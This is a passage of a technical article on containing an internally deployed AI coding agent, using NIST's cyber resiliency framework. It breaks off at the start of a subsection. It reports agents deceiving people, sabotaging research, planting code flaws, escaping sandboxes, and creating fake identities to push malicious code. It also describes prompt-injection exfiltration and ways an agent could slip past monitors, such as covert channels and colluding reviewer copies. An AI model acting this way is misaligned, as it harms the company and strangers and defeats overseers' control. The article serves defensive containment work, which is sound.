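# Containing an Internally Deployed AI Agent with Cyber Resiliency Engineering

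## What cyber resiliency engineering is and why an AI agent is an unusual insider

Cyber resiliency engineering is a branch of systems engineering that aims to keep an organisation working while an attacker is inside its computers. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, published the original framework in 2011. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, later based a handbook on it, *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, Special Publication 800-160 Volume 2, Revision 1, December 2021). The handbook defines cyber resiliency as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions in systems that depend on computing.

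Most security work tries to keep attackers out, or to find them quickly and remove them. Ross and colleagues expect this to fail. They plan for the advanced persistent threat, a skilled and well-resourced attacker who stays hidden in a system for a long time and adapts when the defenders respond. They argue that modern systems are so large that such an attacker will always find an unpatched program, a gullible employee or a weak supplier somewhere. The intruder may then stay for months or years, and in the worst case nobody ever notices. Even an organisation that removes the intruder cannot be certain that the removal was complete.

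The engineer therefore starts by working out which functions the organisation cannot do without, and protects those, if necessary by sacrificing less important parts of the system. Ross and colleagues concede that sometimes the best available result is to slow the intruder down until the essential work is done.

One of their examples of a lasting foothold is the software toolchain, meaning the compilers, code repositories and automated build systems that all of a company's programs pass through. An attacker who controls the toolchain can insert malicious code without the developers' knowledge. A company gives an AI coding agent access to that same toolchain so that it can do its ordinary work.

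### Goals, objectives and techniques

The framework has several layers. The top layer consists of four goals, which restate the definition. *Anticipate* means staying informed and prepared, *withstand* means continuing essential functions under attack, *recover* means restoring those functions, and *adapt* means changing them as threats and technology change.

Eight objectives make the goals more concrete:

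- **Prevent or avoid:** stop an attack from succeeding.
- **Prepare:** keep realistic plans for the trouble that is likely to come.
- **Continue:** keep essential functions going for as long as possible.
- **Constrain:** limit the damage.
- **Reconstitute:** restore as much as possible afterwards, using resources that deserve trust.
- **Understand:** know what depends on what, and what state it is in.
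- **Transform:** change working processes to cope better.
- **Re-architect:** change the design of the systems themselves.

Containing an AI agent falls mostly under the Constrain objective. A company could meet that objective fully by switching the agent off, but the Continue objective rules this out.

The fourteen techniques are the level below the objectives, and each is a class of defensive practices. The table's right-hand column is based on a passage in which Ross and colleagues sort the techniques by whether they rely on detecting the attacker.

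| Technique | What the defender does | Does it rely on detection? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Response | Changes configurations, resources or procedures quickly as risks change | Yes: it responds to signs or warnings of trouble |
| Analytic Monitoring | Watches and analyses many kinds of behaviour, continuously and in a coordinated way | It does the detecting |
| Contextual Awareness | Keeps a current picture of essential functions, threats to them and possible responses | It takes part in the detecting |
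| Coordinated Protection | Makes separate safeguards work together, so that an attacker has to beat several | No |
| Deception | Misleads the attacker, hides valuable assets or plants tainted ones | No |
| Diversity | Uses different kinds of component, so that one flaw does not break them all | No |
| Dynamic Positioning | Spreads functions and resources out, and moves them | In part |
| Non-Persistence | Creates resources when someone needs them and discards them after a limited time | No |
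| Privilege Restriction | Limits what users and components may do, according to who they are and the circumstances | In part |
| Realignment | Restructures systems around the essential work and cuts needless connections | No |
| Redundancy | Keeps several protected copies of critical resources | No |
| Segmentation | Separates parts of a system by how critical and how trustworthy they are | In part |
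| Substantiated Integrity | Checks critical components for corruption | No, though it can reveal an attack's effects |
| Unpredictability | Makes changes at random or in ways an attacker cannot foresee | No |

Eight of the fourteen techniques therefore work without detecting an attacker. Three more need detection only when used in certain ways. For example, a network boundary set in advance works whether or not an alarm goes off, but engineers can redraw a boundary during an incident only if they know the incident is happening. The framework's main attraction for a company that cannot tell whether its agent is trustworthy is that so many of the techniques can work without detection, although whether each one still works against an AI agent is a separate question.

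The techniques can also interfere with each other. For instance, Non-Persistence can complicate Analytic Monitoring, because wiping a machine every hour also erases the evidence on it. Unpredictability is useless alone, so defenders always combine it with another technique, for example by moving a sensitive service at random times.

Of the framework's fourteen techniques, only Deception and Unpredictability are specific to adversaries. Ross and colleagues wrote the other twelve to cover fires, floods and honest mistakes as well, and they say explicitly that Privilege Restriction is meant to limit the harm from unintended actions by authorised people. A company can therefore adopt most of the framework without first deciding whether its agent is hostile or just error-prone.

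### Why a company would contain its own agent

An agent here is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands and using tools. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, for coding, research and operations. It often begins before the public has heard of the model. In August 2026, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* described two unreleased successors to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic staff were already using the more capable one heavily to write software and automate engineering.

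Keeping such a model from the public does not settle whether it is safe. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. According to Novara Media's 2026 article on the two companies' staff and their latest models, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that withholding a model while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe". The reply is correct but incomplete. An unreleased model reaches no customers, but it may have closer access than any released model to the company's source code and to the training of its successors.

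*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* by Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), a memorandum on AI in US government agencies, defines a misaligned model as one whose goals, and therefore whose actions, differ from what its developers or users intended. A model can meet this definition without malice. Mild cases already occur in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

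Experiments have found worse behaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put frontier models into simulated high-stakes jobs and recorded agents that covertly changed code, or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. Pistillo and colleagues collect similar test results, including attempts to disable oversight and to copy the model's own weights (the learned numbers that make it up) elsewhere. They also warn that behaviour in a contrived test may not appear in real use. The experiments show that models can do these things, but they were not designed to measure how often an agent would do them in ordinary work.

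Anthropic's own assessment leaves a similar gap. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed as "very unlikely". The report acknowledges that models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. It also rates catastrophic harm as more likely from internal use than from customers' use, at least for the kinds of misalignment it considers most plausible. If severe, pervasive misalignment did exist unnoticed, the report calls it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

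The risk ratings have also risen. In an earlier report on a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August, according to SC Media, the company had raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how models from both companies got out of internal tests and into other companies' systems that summer.

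None of this proves that any deployed agent is plotting anything. But much of the reassurance comes from observing models in tests, where a capable misaligned model might behave well. Containment is meant to limit the damage if the assessment is wrong.

### Nadella's argument

The best-known statement of this position from industry is *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), an essay that Microsoft's chief executive published on 10 October. Nadella writes that engineers could trace a behaviour of traditional software to a particular path through the code, but nobody can trace a frontier model's outputs to particular training data or weights. Companies are nonetheless giving these models sensitive data and the power to act on it, and they remain responsible for what follows, whatever assurances a supplier gives.

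Nadella would treat every advanced model as an insider risk, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. So the controls on what a model may reach and do must sit outside the model. The essay traces this to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Using one model to check another is worthwhile, but a company that relies on this ends up with what Nadella calls nested black boxes. Every meaningful action should instead leave tamper-proof evidence that a human can read, no model should verify its own work, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

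The instruction to assume that a model is compromised from the start applies NIST's assumption about networks to the model itself. Neely (2026) reports in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that Nadella made the case again in Sydney in November, adding that each agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee has. Microsoft sells identity and security software, so the position suits its business. The essay states design principles and offers no evidence that the controls hold against a capable model. Its weakest claim is that companies have handled powerful insiders for decades and "this isn't new". A comparison with the older adversaries shows which parts of the problem are new.

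### Intruder, employee and agent

| | Outside intruder | Dishonest employee | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Stolen, or won by exploiting a flaw | Granted after hiring and vetting | Granted for the task |
| Relation to the work | Tampers with other people's | Produces a small share | May produce much of it |
| Numbers | One team, with tools | Usually one person | Thousands of sessions on the same weights |
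| Speed | Human, with automation | Human | Machine |
| Physical presence | Possible | Yes | None |
| What the company can do | Block and evict | Question, discipline, prosecute | Pause, copy, rerun, record every command |

An intruder has to break in, obtain better credentials, move from machine to machine and usually keep in touch with someone outside. The defender has a chance to notice each step. A misaligned agent can skip most of them because it starts with the access an intruder is trying to get. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may act within private networks without arousing suspicion, and may not need an outside channel to receive orders.

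Pistillo and colleagues define insider risk as requiring only authorised access and an action that does damage, whether or not the insider intends the damage. An AI agent can meet both conditions, as an employee can. They give the case of Terry Childs, the principal engineer of San Francisco's fibre-optic network, who was authorised to administer the network and then denied the city administrative control over parts of it. No perimeter defence would have helped, because he already had authorised access.

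Comparing the agent to an employee becomes less accurate when the agent writes the company's code. Tampering with a company's code normally leaves a difference between the altered version and the company's original. If the agent wrote the code, there is no clean original to compare it with, and a deliberate flaw can look just like an ordinary bug.

The comparison with a human insider also fails because of the number of agents. Gekker and colleagues describe agents as combining "the hard parts of both" insider and outsider threats, with an insider's broad access and an outsider's scale. Security methods tend to assume either many users with few permissions or a few trusted people with many, and a fleet of agents fits neither. For example, requiring two people to approve a dangerous action works because they bring different knowledge and make different mistakes. Two sessions of one model have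 the same weights, and Gekker and colleagues argue that even separate models with similar training data are likely to share blind spots. A dishonest employee has to risk recruiting an accomplice, whereas a misaligned agent's reviewer may already share its aims, though it may not if the misalignment appears only in certain circumstances. Gekker and colleagues are offering expert judgement, and several of them work for firms that sell AI security services, but the point about correlated mistakes follows from how companies build these systems.

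Speed is a simpler problem. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent may finish acting before a human could have reviewed its actions. An agent can also try thousands of ways into a system in parallel without getting tired.

The NIST handbook is free to download, and developers train models on enormous quantities of public text, so it is prudent to assume that the agent knows all fourteen techniques and the usual ways of implementing them. It may also have legitimate access to the security team's internal documents and the monitoring system's source code. Some employees could read those too, but few would have read everything.

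In some ways, an agent is easier to contain than a human insider. Because it has no body, it cannot plug in a USB stick, follow a colleague through a locked door or read a password off a notebook unless it persuades a person to help. The company can freeze it halfway through a command, save its exact state, and give the same task to a fresh copy to see whether it does the same thing again. It can also record everything the agent reads and types, which few employees would tolerate. Gekker and colleagues add that an AI company running its own model controls the whole stack of hardware and software. It also has few of the confidentiality obligations that a cloud provider has to its customers, so it can inspect traffic that a cloud provider would have to keep private. But the company loses the deterrent of prison, which keeps many employees honest, and nobody has shown that any comparable threat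 would restrain a model.

### How this differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection is a different problem that also ends with an agent doing harm. An outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a comment in borrowed code. The agent may be well-meaning, but it mistakes these instructions for its user's and follows them.

A misaligned agent can be a threat without any outside attacker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "agentic insider threat" and compares the agent to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. The survey defines such an agent as one that behaves correctly under test, so its claim that no test before deployment can detect the agent is true by definition. Real misaligned agents may not always behave correctly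 under test, but a company should still keep watching them after testing ends.

Injected instructions and misalignment from training call for different remedies. An injected instruction is text that a filter may catch and an investigator may later find. It affects only the sessions that read it, so removing the text protects new sessions from it. Misalignment from training is in the model's weights, so every new session starts with it. There is no hostile message to filter, and the lasting fix is to retrain or replace the model.

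Controls on what an agent can reach and do help whether an attacker directs the agent or it acts on its own. Gekker and colleagues write mainly about the first case, but say that the vast majority of that work would also be useful in the second. This is plausible for permissions and network boundaries, but much less so for defences that inspect what the agent reads. The two problems can also occur in the same incident, since an attacker who learns that a model has misaligned aims could give it a task designed to exploit them.

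## Listing what the agent can reach and what harm it could do

Ross and colleagues divide a cyber resiliency analysis into five steps: understand the context, judge how well the system copes today, analyse the system, compare possible improvements and recommend a plan. For an agent, the early work is mostly an inventory of access. The engineer lists the functions the company cannot do without, the assets those functions depend on, and every path from the agent to those assets. In the NIST process, the engineer identifies the functions in the first step and the critical assets and paths at the start of the third. It makes sense to do both together here, because describing how a company uses an agent requires describing what the agent can reach.

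The worked examples use an invented AI company with 500 engineers and 50 code repositories. Its engineers start 20,000 agent sessions a day, or 40 each, and a session lasts 45 minutes on average. That makes 15,000 hours of agent work a day. If the sessions ran evenly around the clock, 625 would be running at any moment. A problem that occurs in one session out of 10,000 occurs twice a day.

### Essential functions and critical assets

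The example company has four essential functions: training models, testing whether they are safe to use, serving customers, and supervising its agents. Without supervision, the company could not tell whether its agents were doing the other three properly, though it is easy to leave off the list because it earns no revenue.

The next items to list are the assets that these functions need. Ross and colleagues call a resource critical if its damage or loss would stop an essential task. They add that a resource shared by many tasks can be critical overall even if no single task would fail without it, and that a resource's importance can vary greatly during a process. For example, the system that runs safety tests matters most in the days before a release decision.

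This definition misses some of what an AI company has to lose. If someone copies the weights, the company still has them, and training and customer service continue. A skewed research result may not interrupt anything either. Ross and colleagues therefore have the engineer review the system a second time as an attacker would, asking what harm is possible, how easily and at what cost. Together, the two passes identify six kinds of critical asset for the example company: weights, training pipelines, production code, evaluation systems, compute and credentials. Credentials are included mainly because they give access to the other five.

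### What companies let their agents reach

Public information about internal agents' access is patchy, but it suggests that the access is broad. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, says that a year earlier the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. The post says that "today that level of access is routine" and that developers are more productive because of it.

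Anthropic splits the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It argues that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as models become more capable and get more access. Its engineers therefore concentrate on capping the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with everything it can reach. The company raised its own risk rating in August, which weakens the claim about likelihood and makes the cap on damage more important.

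*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. It states that internal agents may have access to model weights, safety evaluation pipelines and production code, and may be able to launch training runs. Isolation practices vary by developer. Anthropic reports that it confines only some of its internal agents to a sandbox, while OpenAI requires isolation for any workload that runs model-written or otherwise untrusted code.

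For its first Frontier Risk Report, the evaluation group METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible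 within months, and the companies have released stronger models since, so its reassuring findings may no longer hold.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include leading AI developers, published guidance on agent security in 2026. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* notes that the damage an agent could do grows directly with the permissions people grant it, and recommends limiting an agent to what its task strictly needs. The guidance does not report how many members do this.

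An agent can also run with different settings from those the company intended. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident from the company's report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines that held very sensitive resources. The company was not logging that employee's AI use, and its automated after-the-fact monitoring did not cover it. Old instructions then led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls in development to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. An inventory should therefore record the settings that sessions actually use, including those of any agents they start.

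### Direct grants and indirect access

Direct grants are permissions the company deliberately gave the agent, such as the right to propose changes to a repository. They are fairly easy to list from configuration files and the permission system. Indirect access is everything the agent can bring about through services or people with their own permissions, and it is harder to list.

The build system is a typical service of this kind. Whenever a programmer or an agent proposes a change, it tests the new code by running it with the build system's own credentials. If those credentials allow reading the company's file stores, any code the agent submits can read them too, even though nobody gave the agent that permission.

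Network permissions can also hide indirect access. Anthropic's Cowork product confines Claude to a virtual machine that can contact only approved addresses, which must include Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher demonstrated an attack in which a malicious file contained instructions and an attacker's key to Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the user's folder to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means granting every function available there. The inventory entry should therefore read "can upload files to any account at this address", rather than list only the address. The attack used prompt injection, but a misaligned agent could upload files the same way without injected instructions.

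People extend an agent's reach in a similar way. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions for Claude to read the file holding the employee's cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. It had access to the credentials because it was running on the machine where the employee kept them, though nobody had decided to give it that access. An engineer who downloads an agent's code and runs it on a laptop gives it similar access, even with no outsider involved.

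Agents can also reach each other. When the researcher shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's messaging system, a colleague pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The researchers added a marked string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up. A channel that agents read and write belongs in the inventory even if it holds nothing secret.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes a chain from a person through an application, an agent, a running program and a tool to a resource. Authority should narrow at each link, but the record of what the person authorised is often lost along the way. An engineer can trace these chains by drawing a diagram with a point for every asset, service, credential and group of people, and an arrow from each point to any other it can read, change or run. Everything that can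 be reached by following the arrows from the agent is potentially within its blast radius.

In a large company this soon includes nearly everything, so the engineer also labels each arrow with what it takes to follow it. The agent can follow some arrows in normal operation, some only with a person's approval, and some only if a security control fails. Permissions also change with circumstances. An agent helping to repair a service during an outage may have far more access than it had a few hours earlier, and Ross and colleagues advise recording how a system's use changes under stress and maintenance.

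### Harms that need no boundary to fail

The labels on the arrows lead to the most useful division of harms, between those that are possible only if a boundary fails and those that need only the agent's legitimate access. A boundary here is a control on what the agent can reach or do, such as a sandbox wall or a refused permission.

Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview lists six main ways in which a misaligned model might contribute to serious harm, and four of them may need no boundary to fail:

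- doing safety research badly on purpose across many tasks, which researchers call sandbagging;
- undermining particular pieces of safety research, for instance by skewing a result;
- putting a hidden flaw into code to help a future misaligned model;
- poisoning the data that will train later models.

An agent whose job is to write code, run experiments or prepare data can attempt any of these harms in the course of its work. It can also waste compute within its allowance or send data out through a channel it has permission to use. Human review might catch a flawed change, but it checks the quality of work the agent was already allowed to submit.

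The other two items on Anthropic's list are copying the model's weights out of the company and running a lasting rogue deployment. Copying the weights normally requires getting past one boundary around the weights and another around the network. A rogue deployment could start on compute the agent legitimately has, but to outlast the agent's session it would need compute or credentials that the company meant to withhold.

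The distinctive problem with an agent is that it can do harm through legitimate access. Security engineers have worked for decades on keeping programs inside boundaries. They can test a boundary by attacking it, and an escape is clearly a violation once someone notices it. But an agent that deliberately makes an experiment weak breaks no rule that a machine can check. Anthropic makes a similar point about data theft by a hijacked agent, which leaves only a successful, authorised request in the log. Dishonest employees present the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

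Boundaries are still just as important. The theft of a model's weights could do more lasting damage than any single bad result, and in the summer's best-known incident, OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox and into another company, Hugging Face. Subtle sabotage also takes skill, and METR found the agents of early 2026 much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement than at engineering. But the two kinds of harm can combine. An agent could use only its legitimate access to slip a flaw into a security tool's code, and that flaw could later let every other session cross a boundary.

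### The AI Security Institute's incident

A case from July 2026 shows how much agents can do without escaping their virtual machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents attempt hacking challenges. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the virtual machines isolated the agents from the institute's other systems. The testers gave them internet access so the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

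In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people files and messages to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials left behind.

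A human maintainer rejected the malicious change, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. The agent did use Tor to get round some of GitHub's network restrictions, but it did not get past AISI's. Bhushan calls the incident an "authority failure", in which an agent goes beyond its task using abilities it already has, and contrasts it with a "containment failure", in which an agent defeats security controls to gain more access. In an inventory, the internet access that the testers granted for downloading tools would also count as the ability to open accounts, publish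 code and write to strangers.

The rate of 10 in 122 is of little use for predicting what agents would do in ordinary coding work, because these agents had a hacking task and no filters, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. In some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, although in others agents overstepped even with the instructions they needed. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real. The case is good evidence of what a broad grant of access makes possible, which is what an inventory has to record. AISI now requires an active justification for internet access in each evaluation.

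### An access table for one agent

In one of the example company's 20,000 daily sessions, an agent has to fix a failing test in the training code. The agent receives three direct grants. It can read one repository and propose changes to it. It can install software from a package mirror, which is the company's internal copy of public code libraries. If a requested package is missing, the mirror fetches it from the internet. The agent can also use up to four GPU-hours of compute. A GPU-hour is one hour on one of the chips that run AI models.

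| Asset | Direct grant | Indirect path | Harm with legitimate access alone | Harm that needs a boundary to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pipelines | Read and propose changes in 1 of 50 repositories | Training jobs run the code once an engineer merges it | A hidden flaw that passes review | Changing the code without review |
| Weights | None | Training jobs load and save weights with their own credentials | Merged code that quietly damages the next model | Copying weights out of the company |
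| Evaluation systems | The tests in its repository | Safety evaluations use a library from the same repository | A test that passes when it should fail | Altering stored results |
| Production code | None | Customer services use the same library | A flaw that spreads with the library | Changing a live service directly |
| Compute | 4 GPU-hours | The build system runs tests on its own machines | Wasted or unrelated work within the allowance | Jobs that outlive the session |
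| Credentials | Short-lived keys for the repository, mirror and compute | The build system and engineers run the agent's code with theirs | Code that reads an engineer's keys when run on a laptop | Taking keys from a protected store |

The agent can indirectly reach all six kinds of asset, mostly because other systems run the code it writes, even though its direct grants look modest and include none for weights or production code. The compute allowance is small for one session, but if all 20,000 sessions had the same allowance and used it fully, they would consume 80,000 GPU-hours a day, equivalent to about 3,333 GPUs running continuously.

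The package mirror is not a critical asset, but it needs its own entry because it gives the agent a way out of the company. Without exploiting any flaw, the agent could encode small amounts of data in the names of the packages it requests. If the mirror's software has a flaw, the agent might get much further. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox through a vulnerable package proxy. Frontier Model Forum repeats a rule of thumb that an agent is most dangerous when it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Untrusted content matters for prompt injection, but a misaligned agent needs only the other two to leak data, and this agent has both.

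The company can fill in one table for each common type of task, rather than 20,000 tables a day, and update each one whenever a tool, a permission or a dependency between repositories changes. This takes engineers' time but does not slow any session. If the logs show that a session accessed something missing from the table, either the table is wrong or the session had more access than anyone intended. Logs that show no such access don't prove the table is complete, because they record only the paths that agents have already used. An engineer should therefore also start from a real session's permissions and try to reach each asset.

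## Testing which techniques carry over to an AI agent

An access table shows what an agent could damage, but not which of NIST's fourteen techniques would prevent that damage. A technique's record against human attackers is a poor guide to how well it would work against an AI agent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns policymakers that designing protections with only human adversaries in mind is unacceptable, and the same applies to a company choosing controls for its agents.

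An engineer can screen each technique with six questions.

| Question | Does the technique still work when the adversary... | If not, it relies on an adversary who... |
|---|---|---|
| Access | already holds valid access? | has to break in |
| Knowledge | knows the defence exists and how it works? | cannot learn about the defence and plan around it |
| Disguise | does harm through acts that look like assigned work? | has to do something visibly out of place |
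| Copies | runs as many copies with the same disposition? | works alone, or beside colleagues who might object |
| Memory | needs to keep nothing in the system between sessions? | needs a lasting foothold |
| Speed | acts faster than people respond? | works at a human pace |

The access question identifies techniques that depend on the adversary being an outsider. The knowledge question identifies techniques that work only against unintelligent threats. This is a real risk because Ross and colleagues wrote twelve of the fourteen techniques to cover accidents as well as attacks, and an agent, unlike a fire, can find out where the company keeps its backups.

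The agent may also be skilled enough to use what it learns. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* concludes that frontier agents can carry out complex cybersecurity tasks independently, including finding new vulnerabilities. In the ExploitGym benchmark, an agent receives an input that triggers a software flaw and must build a working attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks. Anthropic has since built stronger models.

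Two common controls each fail one of the screening questions. Signature-based detection looks for patterns known from earlier attacks. It fails the disguise question because a deliberately weakened experiment matches no known attack. Static role-based access gives each job a fixed set of permissions. It fails the access question because it doesn't limit what an agent does with them. Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025), written with RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls systems that rely on these controls insufficient for AI agents.

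The memory question is easy to overlook. An intruder usually leaves something behind, such as a hidden account, to get back in. A misaligned agent doesn't have to, because the company starts its next session with the same weights and fresh credentials. Failures on speed are often easier to fix, since an automatic response can sometimes replace a human one. They still matter because, as Siddik points out, speed can make any other weakness worse. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents reportedly took thousands of actions.

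### What a technique can still do after failing a question

A technique that fails one question may still be worth having. Ross and colleagues provide five terms for the effects of a defence on an attack, and an engineer can use them to record which effects the technique still has.

| Effect | Meaning | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Steer the attack away from valuable assets by deterring, diverting or misleading the attacker | The agent tries a decoy credential instead of a real one |
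| Preclude | Keep the attack from happening or from having any effect | The agent's machine has no connection to the weights |
| Impede | Make the attack harder or slower, or confine it | The agent needs three approvals instead of one |
| Limit | Reduce the damage, or how long it lasts | Engineers restore a damaged repository within an hour |
| Expose | Detect the attack, or help people understand it and warn others | A log shows which sessions changed a file |

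Suppose the example company removes the email program from its agents' machines. This precludes sending data out by email if the attacker can use only the tools already installed. But a coding agent can write its own email program in a minute or so, so the removal barely impedes it. If the company also cuts the machines' network connections, that precludes email again, even if the agent understands the defence perfectly.

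Deterrence, one form of redirection, is the hardest effect to claim for an agent. Gruetzemacher argues that strong defences could deter an AI system from seizing control by making its plans less certain to work. This is plausible for a system that plans carefully, but Gruetzemacher offers no test of whether any model behaves this way, and also notes that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon might take large risks. Deterrence may help, but the company should not rely on it.

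### Four techniques put through the test

Realignment, Coordinated Protection, Contextual Awareness and Dynamic Positioning shape the whole arrangement around an agent, so it makes sense to test them first. The other ten come up where their controls do:

- Privilege Restriction in "Restricting the agent's privileges";
- Segmentation in "Separating the agent's environment and limiting what leaves it";
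- Non-Persistence in "Resetting what the agent can keep between sessions";
- Substantiated Integrity and Diversity in "Checking the agent's work before relying on it";
- Analytic Monitoring, Deception and Unpredictability in "Monitoring, decoys and random audits";
- Adaptive Response and Redundancy in "Stopping the agent and restoring trusted systems".

Dynamic Positioning has two columns below because it combines two ideas that give very different results.

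| Question | Realignment | Coordinated Protection | Contextual Awareness | Moving assets the agent uses | Splitting assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Knowledge | Yes | In part | In part | No | Yes |
| Disguise | No | In part | No | No | No |
| Copies | Yes | In part | Yes | No | In part |
| Memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Speed | Yes | In part | In part | No | Yes |

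#### Realignment

Realignment means structuring a system around the work it exists to do. For an agent, the most useful parts are limiting each machine to an approved purpose and removing functions and connections that the purpose doesn't require. The example company's agent that fixes failing tests could work on a machine with one repository, a compiler, the test programs and the packages the repository needs, all installed beforehand. The machine would have no browser, chat, email or package mirror. With tools installed in advance, the AI Security Institute's testers might also not have needed to give their agents internet access in July.

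Realignment passes five questions because it removes options before the session starts. A valid credential is useless for a service the machine cannot contact. Every copy of the agent lacks the same connection, and nobody has to notice or outpace the agent. The drawback is that any flaw in the standard environment is available to all 20,000 sessions.

Realignment fails completely against disguise in one respect. An agent can plant a hidden flaw using only its assigned repository, and realignment does nothing to expose it. It only impedes the agent by confining the first act of sabotage to the code the agent was working on.

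The time engineers spend on approvals depends on how often the fixed environment lacks something a session needs. If 5% of sessions need another package, engineers would receive 1,000 requests a day. At three minutes each, approvals would take 50 hours a day, or six minutes per engineer. Requests should fall as the company adds popular packages, but additions also weaken the technique, because engineers add functions for one awkward task and never remove them. A monthly comparison of what the machines contain with what sessions used would show this buildup.

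#### Coordinated Protection

Controls need to be consistent, so that none leaves a gap or undoes another, and independent, so that one trick does not defeat them all. An agent causes more trouble for independence than for consistency.

Suppose an AI agent plants a hidden flaw in one of every 10,000 sessions, which comes to two flaws a day. Each change goes through automated tests, a model's review and then a person's review, and each check misses one flaw in ten. If the misses are independent, one flaw in 1,000 gets past all three checks, or about one every 500 days. If the reviewing model is a copy of the agent and deliberately approves its flaws, one gets through every 50 days. If the agent also wrote the tests so that they would pass, only the human reviewer can stop a flaw, and one gets through every five days.

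The controls pass the disguise question only if at least one of them evaluates the work itself, because more permission checks don't help against an agent that has permission. An agent that knows all the controls can also look for gaps between them. One such gap appeared in Anthropic's incident with an open-ended cluster task, when the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. The controls are fast enough if they block an action until someone approves it, but not if they allow it while someone investigates.

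Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Siddik describes how commercial models' safety filters blocked Hugging Face's responders from analysing real attack commands and malicious code, because the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. A company should check before an incident whether its investigators have a model that will do this work.

To test whether two checks are independent, the company can plant known flaws and see which ones each check misses. If the checks are independent and each misses 10% of the flaws, both should miss the same flaw in about one case in 100. If both miss the same eight in 100, they share a blind spot. This test can fail, though, because a model that protects its own copies could recognise the planted flaws and report them all. Using a different model as reviewer might add two minutes to each session. That would be 667 hours of waiting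 a day, or about 4% of the 15,000 hours of agent work.

#### Contextual Awareness

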